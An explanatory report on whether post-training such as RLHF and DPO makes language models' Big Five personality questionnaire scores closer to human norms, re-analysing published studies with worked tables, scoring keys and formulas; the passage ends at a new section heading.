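# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback make language models more human-like in personality ratings?

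## What is compared: base models, tuned models and human personality scores

A large language model computes the probability of each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Companies train the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. Pretraining on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, produces a base model. All the training that then turns the base model into an assistant is called post-training, and the result is a tuned model. The best-known part of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of several answers is better and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

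Since 2022, researchers have given base and tuned models the questionnaires psychologists use to measure human personality, and have asked which kind gives more human-like answers. A model's answers to items about itself are called its self-report, by analogy with human self-reports.

Either base models or RLHF-tuned models could plausibly score closer to humans. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including grumpy and anxious people, so a base model might reproduce something like the human mix of personalities. RLHF rewards a model for giving answers that raters like in an assistant, without asking them whether an answer sounds like an average person. But a base model often fails to treat a question as a question, and its scores don't mean much unless it does.

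### From base model to chat model

Base and tuned models respond differently to very simple prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?" A base model might extend the pattern by continuing with the same question about Germany and Italy, while a tuned model answers Paris. Lambert also shows a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, correctly completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006 and then running on into fragments about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. A base model's "answer" to a personality item is likewise whatever continuation the model computes as probable after the text of the questionnaire, and it need not describe any one speaker.

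The classic method for turning a base model into a tuned model comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers used the work of 40 contractors to turn the base model GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. This step, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), keeps the next-word objective of pretraining and changes only the text. Next, the contractors ranked the models' answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a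 reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward models usually rest on a simple assumption about preferences, the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

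A rater has a 50% chance of preferring either of two responses with equal rewards, and about an 88% chance of preferring a response whose reward is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model so that its rewards make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

The reinforcement learning step then maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the instruction-tuned model. The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain. The problem has an exact solution:

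$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to remove the need for a separate reward model. Solving it for the reward $r$ gives an expression containing the ratio of new to old probabilities and a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so a developer can train the language model directly on the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. RLHF and DPO are both forms of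 preference tuning, which is any post-training on judgements of which answer is better.

Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of one group, chiefly their contractors and the researchers. These people did not judge personality as such. Of the customer prompts used for the reward model, 45.6% asked for text generation, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% asked for brainstorming. Any effect of preference tuning on how a model fills in a personality questionnaire would therefore come from generalization from judgements about quite different tasks.

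Post-training recipes have grown since 2022. Lambert describes a third kind of post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, replaces the rater. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, used roughly a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers.

Some developers also shape personality on purpose. Lambert's chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes "character training", which Anthropic added with its Claude 3 models to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic's Amanda Askell has said that the model generates questions relevant to a desired trait, generates answers, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait, all without human data. Lambert calls the practice largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.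 This makes the effect of human feedback on personality harder to isolate, because a chat model's calm and considerate profile could owe a good deal to a stage that involves no human feedback, and outsiders mostly cannot tell whether it does.

### What studies mean by "RLHF"

Lambert remarks that "RLHF" has in common speech become a name for several overlapping methods, and the personality studies share the habit. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared six small base models with the "Instruct" version of each. They label the difference "instructional alignment", which a footnote defines as phases "such as RLHF, DPO, or instruction tuning". Their pairs come from four developers, and the recipes behind them differ:

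- For the one Mistral model, *Mistral 7B* (2023) describes fine-tuning on public instruction datasets, which is instruction tuning alone.
- For the Llama 3 family, from which two pairs come, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Meta's researchers had also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better.
- For the two Qwen2.5 models, *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning and then two stages of reinforcement learning, the second with a reward model.
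- OLMo 2, according to Lambert, followed the Tülu 3 recipe, with instruction tuning, preference data and verifiable rewards.

An average over these pairs can show the effect of post-training, but not of RLHF specifically, because at least one of the six models had no RLHF. Developers' labels don't reliably show whether a model had RLHF either. For example, *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes DPO in a section headed "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback".

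Researchers ran the first personality tests on the GPT-3 family. For months, people mistakenly believed that OpenAI had trained one of these models, text-davinci-002, with RLHF. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the error, which its writer had helped to spread. OpenAI had trained the model by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that human labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It used RLHF with PPO only for the successor, text-davinci-003.

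Even with this correction, RLHF may have influenced the model indirectly. The highly rated outputs used for fine-tuning came from a mix of earlier trained models. If some of those had gone through RLHF, the model could have picked up their habits without going through RLHF itself. The same could happen with any instruction tuning on text from existing chatbots, which is now common (Tülu 3 drew part of its instruction data from GPT-4o). "Tuned model" is therefore the safer term wherever a study does not isolate the RLHF stage.

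### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

The questionnaires in these studies mostly measure the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists use to summarize differences between people. They are openness (curiosity, imagination, interest in art), conscientiousness (diligence, order), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (trust, consideration) and neuroticism (anxiety, moodiness), the opposite of emotional stability.

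The Big Five Inventory (BFI) is a common personality test with 44 short items, and it takes a person five to ten minutes. Its items came from ordinary words for people, as Soto and John (2017) recount in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. Expert judges chose the adjectives from a list of 300 that related to one of the five traits. Analyses of how observers described people narrowed these to about 100, and the test's makers expanded the most typical ones into phrases such as "is outgoing, sociable".

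Each phrase completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who…", and the respondent picks a number from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). A statement rated on a scale of agreement like this is called a Likert item. The scoring key in *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* lists "is relaxed, handles stress well" under neuroticism as a reverse-keyed item, meaning that agreement indicates less of the trait. A respondent who agrees a little answers 4, which the scorer subtracts from 6 to get 2. The neuroticism score is the average of eight items, three of them reverse-keyed. Someone who answers 4 to those three (relaxed, emotionally stable, calm in tense situations) and 2 to the other five (depressed, tense, worried, moody, nervous) gets a neuroticism score of 2.0.

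Reverse-keyed items are meant to counter acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever their content. A respondent who answers 5 throughout has agreed strongly both that it "is talkative" and that it "tends to be quiet", and on a balanced scale the two answers cancel out. The BFI is not quite balanced. Soto and John point out that its openness scale has eight items where agreement indicates openness and only two reversed items, because everyday language has more words for intellectual and creative people than for their opposites. Answering 5 to every item, regardless of content, therefore produces an openness score of 4.2, which is higher than the average person's.

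The formula for preference tuning shows how training could change the answers to an item like these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction-tuned model gives each of the five answers a probability of 20%, and that each step towards agreement adds β to the reward. After tuning, the answer 5 has a probability of about 64% and the answer 1 about 1%. The average answer rises from 3.0 to about 4.5, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, falls from 1.41 to about 0.87. The same reward both raises the average and narrows the spread, so comparing only averages would miss the narrowing.

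### Four meanings of "human-like"

Studies usually call a model human-like when its mean scores are close to human norms, which are the means and spreads of scores from a large sample of people who answered the same questionnaire. This comparison is simple to compute, but it is easy to read too much into it, as the next part shows.

A stricter comparison would also require the spread of a model's answers to be human-like. Han and colleagues put every item to each model 27 times (three prompts, three randomness settings, three repetitions) and found that the tuned models varied less than the base models on five of six scales. Less variation looks more human if the model stands for one person, since a person's answers do not change completely from one sitting to the next, but less human if it stands for a population, since people differ a good deal from one another.

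Models and people can also be compared on how traits relate to each other. In people, scores on different scales rise and fall together in known ways. A set of answers can have the right means and spreads without any of these patterns, as would happen if each trait's scores were shuffled among a thousand people. Han and colleagues used questionnaires to examine how the Big Five relate to self-regulation, roughly the capacity to steer oneself towards goals. In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, much as in human studies, but in the base models it had no reliable link to neuroticism. The comparison is loose because the human patterns hold across different people, whereas these regressions use repeated outputs from six models.

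These three meanings concern only the questionnaire, while the fourth is agreement with something outside it. One version compares the model's self-report with human ratings of the personality shown in its output. Another tests how well the model predicts real people's answers. A model could do this well even if its own default profile resembled hardly anyone's.

Studies of personality in language models sometimes test how well a model rates other people's personalities, for instance from their social media posts. Accuracy on this separate task is evidence of how well the model judges people, but not of what its own personality profile looks like.

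### A worked example with three GPT models

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, June 2026) provides data for testing the most common of these meanings. The study mainly examined how assigned traits affect cooperation in a game, but the researchers first gave the BFI to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, 20 times each. They compared the average scores with human norms that Srivastava and colleagues published in 2003.

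The table gives these means. The figures in brackets, calculated for this report, are each score's distance from the human mean in human standard deviations (SDs). The last two columns are for two imaginary respondents, one that answers 3 to every item and one that answers 5.

| Trait | People: mean, SD | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Always 3 | Always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98, 0.66 | 4.58 (+0.9) | 4.68 (+1.1) | 4.69 (+1.1) | 3.00 (−1.5) | 4.20 (+0.3) |
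| Conscientiousness | 3.55, 0.73 | 4.06 (+0.7) | 4.12 (+0.8) | 4.69 (+1.6) | 3.00 (−0.8) | 3.22 (−0.4) |
| Extraversion | 3.18, 0.90 | 3.78 (+0.7) | 3.15 (0.0) | 3.10 (−0.1) | 3.00 (−0.2) | 3.50 (+0.4) |
| Agreeableness | 3.66, 0.72 | 4.24 (+0.8) | 4.27 (+0.8) | 4.27 (+0.8) | 3.00 (−0.9) | 3.22 (−0.6) |
| Neuroticism | 3.04, 0.88 | 1.96 (−1.2) | 1.98 (−1.2) | 2.11 (−1.1) | 3.00 (0.0) | 3.50 (+0.5) |
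| Mean gap, ignoring sign | | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

GPT-5, for instance, scores 4.69 on conscientiousness, against a human mean of 3.55. The difference of 1.14 is about 1.6 times the human standard deviation of 0.73. Across the five traits, GPT-5's scores are on average 0.93 standard deviations from the human mean.

The respondent that always answers 3 does better, at 0.68. A respondent that answers at random would also do better, since its scores also average 3. The one that strongly agrees with everything, including contradictory items, comes closest to the human means. Those means are not far from the middle of the scale, so uninformative answers can produce scores close to them. This matters for any comparison with base models, some of which answer near the midpoint. A small gap is weak evidence of human-like personality unless the study also shows that the answers depend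 on the content of the items, for example that a model which agrees it is talkative disagrees that it is quiet.

Taking the average as the target is also odd, because if human scores roughly follow a bell curve, a person picked at random lies about 0.80 standard deviations from the mean on any given trait. GPT-4o is therefore about as far from average as a typical person, and GPT-5 is only a little further. The direction of the gaps is more striking. All three models in the table score as more open, more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic than people on average, which is flattering on all four traits. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may favour socially desirable answers. Their figures can't be used to test this explanation or to trace the pattern to RLHF, because all three models are tuned and the study includes no base model.

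The study's standard deviations for models and for people measure different things. The human values, 0.66 to 0.90, measure how much people differ from each other when each fills in the questionnaire once, while the model values, 0.11 to 0.39, measure how much one model's scores vary over 20 runs. Sakai and colleagues take the small model values as a sign that each model has a stable and internally consistent personality, but the proper human comparison would be how much one person's scores vary on retaking the test. The model values also depend partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. The researchers found that changing it altered the variance but left the averages about the same.

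A small spread over runs is evidence that a score is reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives a similar result, but not that it is valid, meaning that it reflects the trait it is named after. The respondent that always answers 3 has a spread of zero, so it is perfectly reliable. To measure a model's counterpart of the human spread, a researcher would need many different respondents, which could be simulated by prompting the model to answer as many different people. Even then, the result would describe the model together with the prompts.

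## 2022 to 2023: First tests on the GPT-3 family

The claim that RLHF makes a model's personality scores more human-like emerged in 2023, building on earlier reports that GPT-3 and related models scored much like people. Most of those reports compared average scores, and the models they tested differed in much more than RLHF. When the scores are compared with published human norms, they support the claim far less than they seemed to at the time.

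### Human-like averages in GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave GPT-3 the HEXACO, a 60-item questionnaire that scores honesty-humility alongside five traits close to the Big Five. They used 11 temperature settings and collected 100 answers to every item at all but the lowest. The average scores ran from 3.05 for emotionality to 3.75 for honesty-humility, within or near the range of the four human comparison samples. Extraversion, for example, averaged 3.51, compared with 3.47 for male and 3.49 for female college students.

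GPT-3 resembled people only in its average scores. Its standard deviations were 0.13 to 0.17, compared with 0.49 to 0.71 for people, and the correlations between its traits followed no consistent human pattern. It is also unclear whether the model was tuned, because Miotto and colleagues call it "DaVinci", a name OpenAI used for the base model and for several tuned successors.

The first comparison between base and tuned models used the Machine Personality Inventory (MPI), which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) built from public-domain items in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. Its 120-item version draws on the IPIP-NEO-120, a questionnaire for people that Johnson (2014) developed in *Measuring thirty facets of the Five Factor Model*. The IPIP-NEO-120 has 24 short phrases for each of the Big Five traits, such as "Worry about things" and "Love large parties".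 The MPI prompt presents a phrase as a statement about "you" and offers five options, from (A) very accurate to (E) very inaccurate.

For each trait, Jiang and colleagues report the average score and σ, the standard deviation of that trait's item scores after reversing the reverse-keyed items. A consistently sociable respondent gives similar scores on all 24 extraversion items, so σ is low. Among 619,150 people who had answered Johnson's items, the typical individual's σ was about 1.0.

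The 2023 version of the paper covers six models and concludes that GPT-3.5 (in fact text-davinci-003) and Alpaca have human-level consistency on all five traits and score closest to people. In the summary table below, the first column of figures is the average distance from the human mean over the five traits, in points on the five-point scale, and the second is the average σ.

| Model | Post-training | Gap from human means | σ |
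|---|---|---|---|
| BART | none | 0.86 | 1.87 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | none | 0.69 | 1.47 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | none | 0.51 | 1.33 |
| T0++ 11B | instruction tuning | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Alpaca 7B | instruction tuning | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| text-davinci-003 | instruction tuning, RLHF | 0.26 | 1.54 |
| People | – | 0 | 1.03 |
| Always 3 | – | 0.46 | 0 |

The conclusion holds for average scores, since Alpaca and text-davinci-003 are much closer to people than the three base models, and closer than the respondent that always answers 3. For consistency, it holds only for Alpaca. The σ of text-davinci-003 is about 50% larger than people's and also larger than that of GPT-Neo or GPT-NeoX, neither of which had any post-training. The openness score of text-davinci-003 averages 3.50 with a σ of 1.76, close to the maximum of 1.94 possible at that average. Most of its answers must therefore have been at the extremes,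 some indicating high openness and some low, and they happened to average out near the human mean. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) describes a similar inconsistency across several inventories and refers to a "non-human level of variability". GPT-3.5's high scores on extraversion and agreeableness conflicted with its answers on a clinical questionnaire.

The ranking does not show that RLHF in particular makes models more human-like. Alpaca, the model closest to people, was not trained with RLHF. Researchers at Stanford made it by fine-tuning Meta's base model LLaMA 7B on about 52,000 instructions with answers. The answers came from text-davinci-003, so RLHF could have affected Alpaca indirectly. But T0++, the other model with only instruction tuning, is further from people than the largest base model. None of the tuned models is compared with its own base model, so the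 effect of post-training can't be separated from the effects of size and pretraining text. Jiang and colleagues link consistency to a model's general capability.

A base model's distance from the human averages can mean little, as BART's results show. Johnson's scoring key counts 17 of the 24 neuroticism items towards the trait and 7 against it, so a respondent that always picks "very accurate" scores (17 × 5 + 7 × 1) / 24 = 3.83, with a σ of 1.82. BART's figures are exactly the same. On the other four traits, BART's σ is also the largest that its average allows, so every answer scored either 1 or 5. The most likely explanation is that BART chose the first option, "very accurate", for every item. If so, its gap of 0.86 from the human means comes from the scoring key, not from personality.

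Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on web text by many people acquires many personalities but displays only their average. That would predict human-like averages in base models, which their own data do not show. Their other results show that a model's default score is one of many it can produce. When text-davinci-003 was given a short portrait of an agreeable person to adopt, its agreeableness score rose from 3.58 to 5.00, and a neurotic portrait raised its neuroticism score from 3.12 to 3.75. People recruited online then compared short essays written with and without such portraits. Most judges saw the intended change in nine of ten conditions; the exception was low conscientiousness, where 45% did.

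Later writers repeated the MPI result less precisely. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) attributes human-like scores and internal consistency to models including BART and GPT-Neo, "especially those of the GPT family".

### From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003

*RealBehavior* (2023), a study from Fudan University, made the explicit link to RLHF. It tested three successive tuned models, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses OpenAI's documentation to trace how these models were developed. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 from the original GPT-3 base model, davinci, and text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002, a newer model whose training data included billions of lines of code. Both had supervised fine-tuning only, and OpenAI added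 RLHF to text-davinci-002 to make text-davinci-003.

The first step changes the base model and keeps the tuning method, while the second adds RLHF to a model that already had instruction tuning. Only the second step is relevant to RLHF. It cannot show how RLHF compares with no tuning, because *RealBehavior* leaves out code-davinci-002, the base model for both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Other things may also have changed between 002 and 003. Ye and colleagues note that OpenAI's documents do not list the tasks used for supervised fine-tuning.

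The Fudan researchers used two questionnaires, the IPIP-NEO-120 and a 100-item set of Big Five markers with 20 items per trait. Their prompt resembled the MPI's but listed the options in the opposite order, from very inaccurate to very accurate. They ran the prompt at five temperatures from 0 to 1, four times at each setting above 0, and took the most frequent answer to each item. Temperature had little effect on the scores.

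The researchers compared the results with averages from 320,128 people. They credit these averages to Johnson's 2014 paper, but a sample of that size appears in Kajonius and Johnson's 2019 study of the same questionnaire, *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*. The people were American volunteers, averaging 28 years old, who had visited a website that offered feedback on their personality. Kajonius and Johnson think the sample is probably unrepresentative, with too many people interested in psychology.

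Kajonius and Johnson's norms run from 4 to 20 because each score is the sum of four items. Dividing by 4 puts them on the models' scale, and subtracting the resulting neuroticism mean from 6 turns it into emotional stability. Their answer options are worded slightly differently, from "almost never" to "almost always", but otherwise the scores are comparable. The figures in brackets are distances from the human mean in human standard deviations.

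| Trait | People: mean, SD | 001 | 002 | 003 | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.43, 0.52 | 3.23 (−0.4) | 3.37 (−0.1) | 3.89 (+0.9) | 3.00 (−0.8) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.74, 0.59 | 2.95 (−1.3) | 3.25 (−0.8) | 4.67 (+1.6) | 3.00 (−1.3) |
| Extraversion | 3.42, 0.59 | 3.49 (+0.1) | 3.55 (+0.2) | 3.57 (+0.3) | 3.00 (−0.7) |
| Agreeableness | 3.72, 0.50 | 2.66 (−2.1) | 2.89 (−1.6) | 4.20 (+1.0) | 3.00 (−1.4) |
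| Emotional stability | 3.23, 0.67 | 2.12 (−1.7) | 2.11 (−1.7) | 2.61 (−0.9) | 3.00 (−0.3) |
| Mean gap, ignoring sign | | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

*RealBehavior* reports that people's scores lie between those of 002 and 003. On this questionnaire, that is true of openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, but people score slightly below all three models on extraversion and well above all three on emotional stability.

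Where the human mean lies between the two models' scores, 003 has gone past it. Conscientiousness moved from 0.8 standard deviations below the mean to 1.6 above. Agreeableness and emotional stability moved closer to the human mean, but the other three traits moved away, and the average distance rose from 0.90 to 0.93. By this measure, the step that added RLHF left the model no more human-like than before, and no more human-like than a respondent that always answers 3.

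The way the models answered did change. The researchers report that 001 and 002 mostly chose the neutral option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", and that 003 was the first to choose the extremes. Much of the rise in scores could therefore reflect a shift away from neutral answers. But the earlier models cannot have been mostly neutral on every trait to the same degree. An average of 2.11 on emotional stability allows at most 13 neutral answers out of 24, and nearly all the others must have been at the unstable end. A tendency to agree with the items may have contributed. Because the scoring key is uneven, a respondent that strongly agrees with every item scores 2.17 on emotional stability, very close to the scores of 001 and 002. Johnson had chosen not to balance the items because he cared more about their internal consistency.

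### The explanation by training goals

The Fudan researchers attribute the pattern to the aims of post-training, which they summarize as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They argue that harmlessness is related to agreeableness and conscientiousness but hardly to extraversion or emotional stability. RLHF should therefore raise agreeableness and conscientiousness the most and bring them closest to human levels.

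On the IPIP-NEO-120 the rises from 002 to 003 fit the first half of this prediction well. Conscientiousness gained 1.42 points and agreeableness 1.31, against about 0.5 each for openness and emotional stability and almost nothing for extraversion. On the 100-item markers, the same two models give a different picture:

- conscientiousness rose by 1.31 points
- emotional stability rose by 1.22
- agreeableness rose by 0.88
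- openness rose by 0.87
- extraversion rose by 0.20

Here emotional stability gained more than agreeableness did. It rose from 2.55 to 3.77, which is the 47.8% increase that the paper reports as its largest, although the text describes this trait as rising only slowly. Openness, which has no obvious connection with harmlessness, rose about as much as agreeableness. Only the large gain in conscientiousness and the tiny one in extraversion appear on both questionnaires. Even for conscientiousness, helpfulness seems at least as good an explanation as harmlessness, since an assistant that does what people ask, carefully and completely, will look conscientious.

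The second half of the prediction fails on the human norms. Conscientiousness is the trait on which 003 is furthest from people.

To support the broader idea that RLHF aligns models with human intent, the researchers cite Ye and colleagues, who write that RLHF enhances a model's ability to produce human-like responses. But Ye and colleagues tested six models on standard language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of reviews, and found 003 about as good as 002 on most and worse on two. None of these tasks measured how human-like a response was. Their remark was about the purpose of RLHF and is not evidence that RLHF makes personality scores human-like.

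### How reliable the scores were

*RealBehavior* tested more thoroughly than earlier papers whether the questionnaires worked on models at all. It checked whether repeated runs agreed, whether the items within a scale agreed with each other, whether different questionnaires agreed, and whether scores matched the behaviour that the models described. The results for the two main questionnaires are below, where 1 is the best possible value.

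| Check | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, IPIP-NEO-120 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Repeated runs, markers | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Items within scale, IPIP-NEO-120 | −2.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Items within scale, markers | −0.07 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| The same for people, IPIP-NEO-120 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
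| The two questionnaires | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| IPIP-NEO-120 and BFI | −0.24 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Behaviour and IPIP-NEO-120 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Behaviour and markers | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The researchers conclude that the tests capture agreeableness and conscientiousness faithfully and extraversion poorly, and they attribute this to RLHF as well. A simpler explanation lies in who the respondents were. The figure for items within a scale is Cronbach's alpha, whose standard form is

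$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j s_j^2}{s_{\text{total}}^2}\right)$$

where $k$ is the number of items, $s_j^2$ is the variance of item $j$ over respondents and $s_{\text{total}}^2$ is the variance of their total scores. If the items rise and fall together from one respondent to the next, the total varies a lot and alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is about 0. A value of −2.64 means that the item variances add up to about 3.5 times the variance of the total, so that differences on some items cancelled differences on others.

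*RealBehavior* tested three models at five temperatures, but temperature hardly mattered, so the sample amounts to little more than three respondents. The three models had almost the same extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO-120, between 3.49 and 3.57, which left almost no difference for the items to measure consistently. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, 003 scored far higher than the other two, and any set of items that registers this one gap will produce high coefficients. The coefficient of 0.98 for agreeableness between the two questionnaires shows that both detected the gap. It is little evidence that they would rank a large and varied group of models correctly, which is what the human coefficients of 0.8 to 0.9 mean for people.

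For the behaviour test, the researchers collected 35 everyday occasions for each trait, such as parties or job interviews. They had GPT-3.5-turbo write ten descriptions of how someone high on the trait would behave on each occasion and ten for someone low on it. They used these 700 descriptions to train a classifier, a smaller language model that learns to tell the two kinds apart, which it did with at least 99% accuracy. They then had 001, 002 and 003 describe what they would do on the same occasions. Each model's behaviour score was the share of its descriptions that the classifier labelled "high". At parties, for example, 001 described itself as introverted and happier in the background, while 003 wrote about socializing and meeting new people.

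These scores rose from 001 to 003 on all five traits, much as the questionnaire scores had. However, the written paragraphs are still self-reports, like the questionnaire answers. No person rated them, and the classifier that did was trained on output from GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI developed from text-davinci-003, so it may recognize traits most easily in 003's style.

The results for emotional stability, which had the highest correlations with behaviour (0.88 and 0.94), are also hard to interpret. In its example pair for this trait, the paper labels the description of a calm and confident job candidate "low" and that of a candidate who struggles to speak up "high". If the whole set was labelled that way, the correlations would mean that models with higher stability scores described less stable behaviour. The direction of the questionnaire score is also uncertain, since 003 gets 2.61 on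 one inventory and 3.77 on the other for supposedly the same trait. If the IPIP-NEO-120 figures were unreversed neuroticism scores, the average distances from people would be 0.76 for 002 and 0.79 for 003. Whichever way the scores run, 003 is no closer to people than 002.

### A comparison with base GPT-3

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) provide the better evidence for the claim in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, although they were studying whether models that avoid toxic sentences might still have unpleasant personalities. They gave the BFI to base GPT-3 (davinci) and text-davinci-003, and a later version of the paper adds models from 2023. They presented the five answer options in all 120 possible orders to keep a preference for the first or last option from distorting the scores, and sampled three answers per order, or 360 per item. They also report average scores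 for Americans.

| Trait | People: mean, SD | Base GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.67, 0.66 | 3.23 (−0.7) | 3.91 (+0.4) | 4.14 (+0.7) | 4.21 (+0.8) |
| Conscientiousness | 3.59, 0.71 | 3.19 (−0.6) | 3.41 (−0.3) | 3.65 (+0.1) | 4.15 (+0.8) |
| Extraversion | 3.39, 0.84 | 3.06 (−0.4) | 3.32 (−0.1) | 3.36 (0.0) | 3.40 (0.0) |
| Agreeableness | 3.78, 0.67 | 3.30 (−0.7) | 3.87 (+0.1) | 4.03 (+0.4) | 4.44 (+1.0) |
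| Neuroticism | 2.90, 0.82 | 2.93 (0.0) | 2.84 (−0.1) | 2.91 (0.0) | 2.32 (−0.7) |
| Mean gap, ignoring sign | | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Here the tuned models of the GPT-3.5 generation are clearly closer to people than base GPT-3 is. A small open model, Llama-2-chat-7B, is closer still, at 0.10. GPT-4 overshoots the human means on four of the five traits and is further from them overall than the base model. If post-training shifts scores in a flattering direction, a moderate shift from near the midpoint will bring them close to the human average and a larger one will take them past it. That would explain both results even if post-training has no tendency to make models human-like as such.

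Base GPT-3's scores all lie between 2.93 and 3.30. Under this design, a model that ignored the items and chose by position would average exactly 3, so much of the gap between GPT-3's scores and people's could come from the model not engaging with the questions. Ye and colleagues found that davinci often gave no usable answer on language tasks unless the prompt ended in a cue such as "Answer". Li and colleagues' prompt ended in such a cue, but they still needed rules for replies that named no option. Base models tend to repeat their prompts, and one rule counted a reply that merely repeated the statement as agreement.

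Davinci is not the base model of text-davinci-003, so the two differ in pretraining as well as in instruction tuning and RLHF. Separating the effects of these differences requires comparing models saved at each stage of a single training process, which researchers began to do in 2024. Repeating the original test would now be difficult because OpenAI has replaced the original davinci base model with *davinci-002*.

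The same models mostly scored higher than people on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism and psychopathy. People average 2.96, 2.97 and 2.09 on the three traits, and base GPT-3 scored 3.13, 3.02 and 2.93. Text-davinci-003 scored 3.54, 3.49 and 2.51, so it was further from people than the base model on the first two traits and closer on the third. GPT-4 also scored above people on Machiavellianism (3.19) and narcissism (3.37), but below them on psychopathy (1.85). The base model's closeness to people on the first two traits again means little, because people average almost exactly 3, the midpoint of the scale, on both.

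Li and colleagues think the tuned models do well on the BFI because its statements use positive language, and that the dark-trait items reveal traits this wording hides. However, their result has not proved stable, as *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) used the same dark-trait questionnaire and found GPT-4 below the human average. Li and colleagues also showed that preference tuning can lower dark-trait scores when it targets them, by applying DPO to Llama-2-chat-7B with question-and-answer pairs from the BFI.

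Three of these studies tested text-davinci-003, so its scores can be compared directly. It scored 3.83 for conscientiousness on the MPI, 4.67 on the IPIP-NEO-120 in *RealBehavior* and 3.41 on the BFI. Its average distance from the human means was 0.26 points on the MPI, 0.53 on the IPIP-NEO-120 and 0.13 on the BFI. The BFI has different items, but the other two tests belong to the same family of 120 items, and the most visible difference between their prompts is the order of the options. The model's conscientiousness scores on those two tests still differ by 0.84 points, more than half of the 1.42-point rise that *RealBehavior* attributes to RLHF.

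## 2023 to 2024: Doubts about giving human questionnaires to models

From 2023, several research groups investigated disagreements like the one between text-davinci-003's scores on two similar tests. They changed features of a test that should not affect the scores, such as option order or wording, and the scores often changed. Some of the faults they found affect base models more than tuned ones, which makes it harder to compare how human-like the two are.

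### Getting an answer out of a base model

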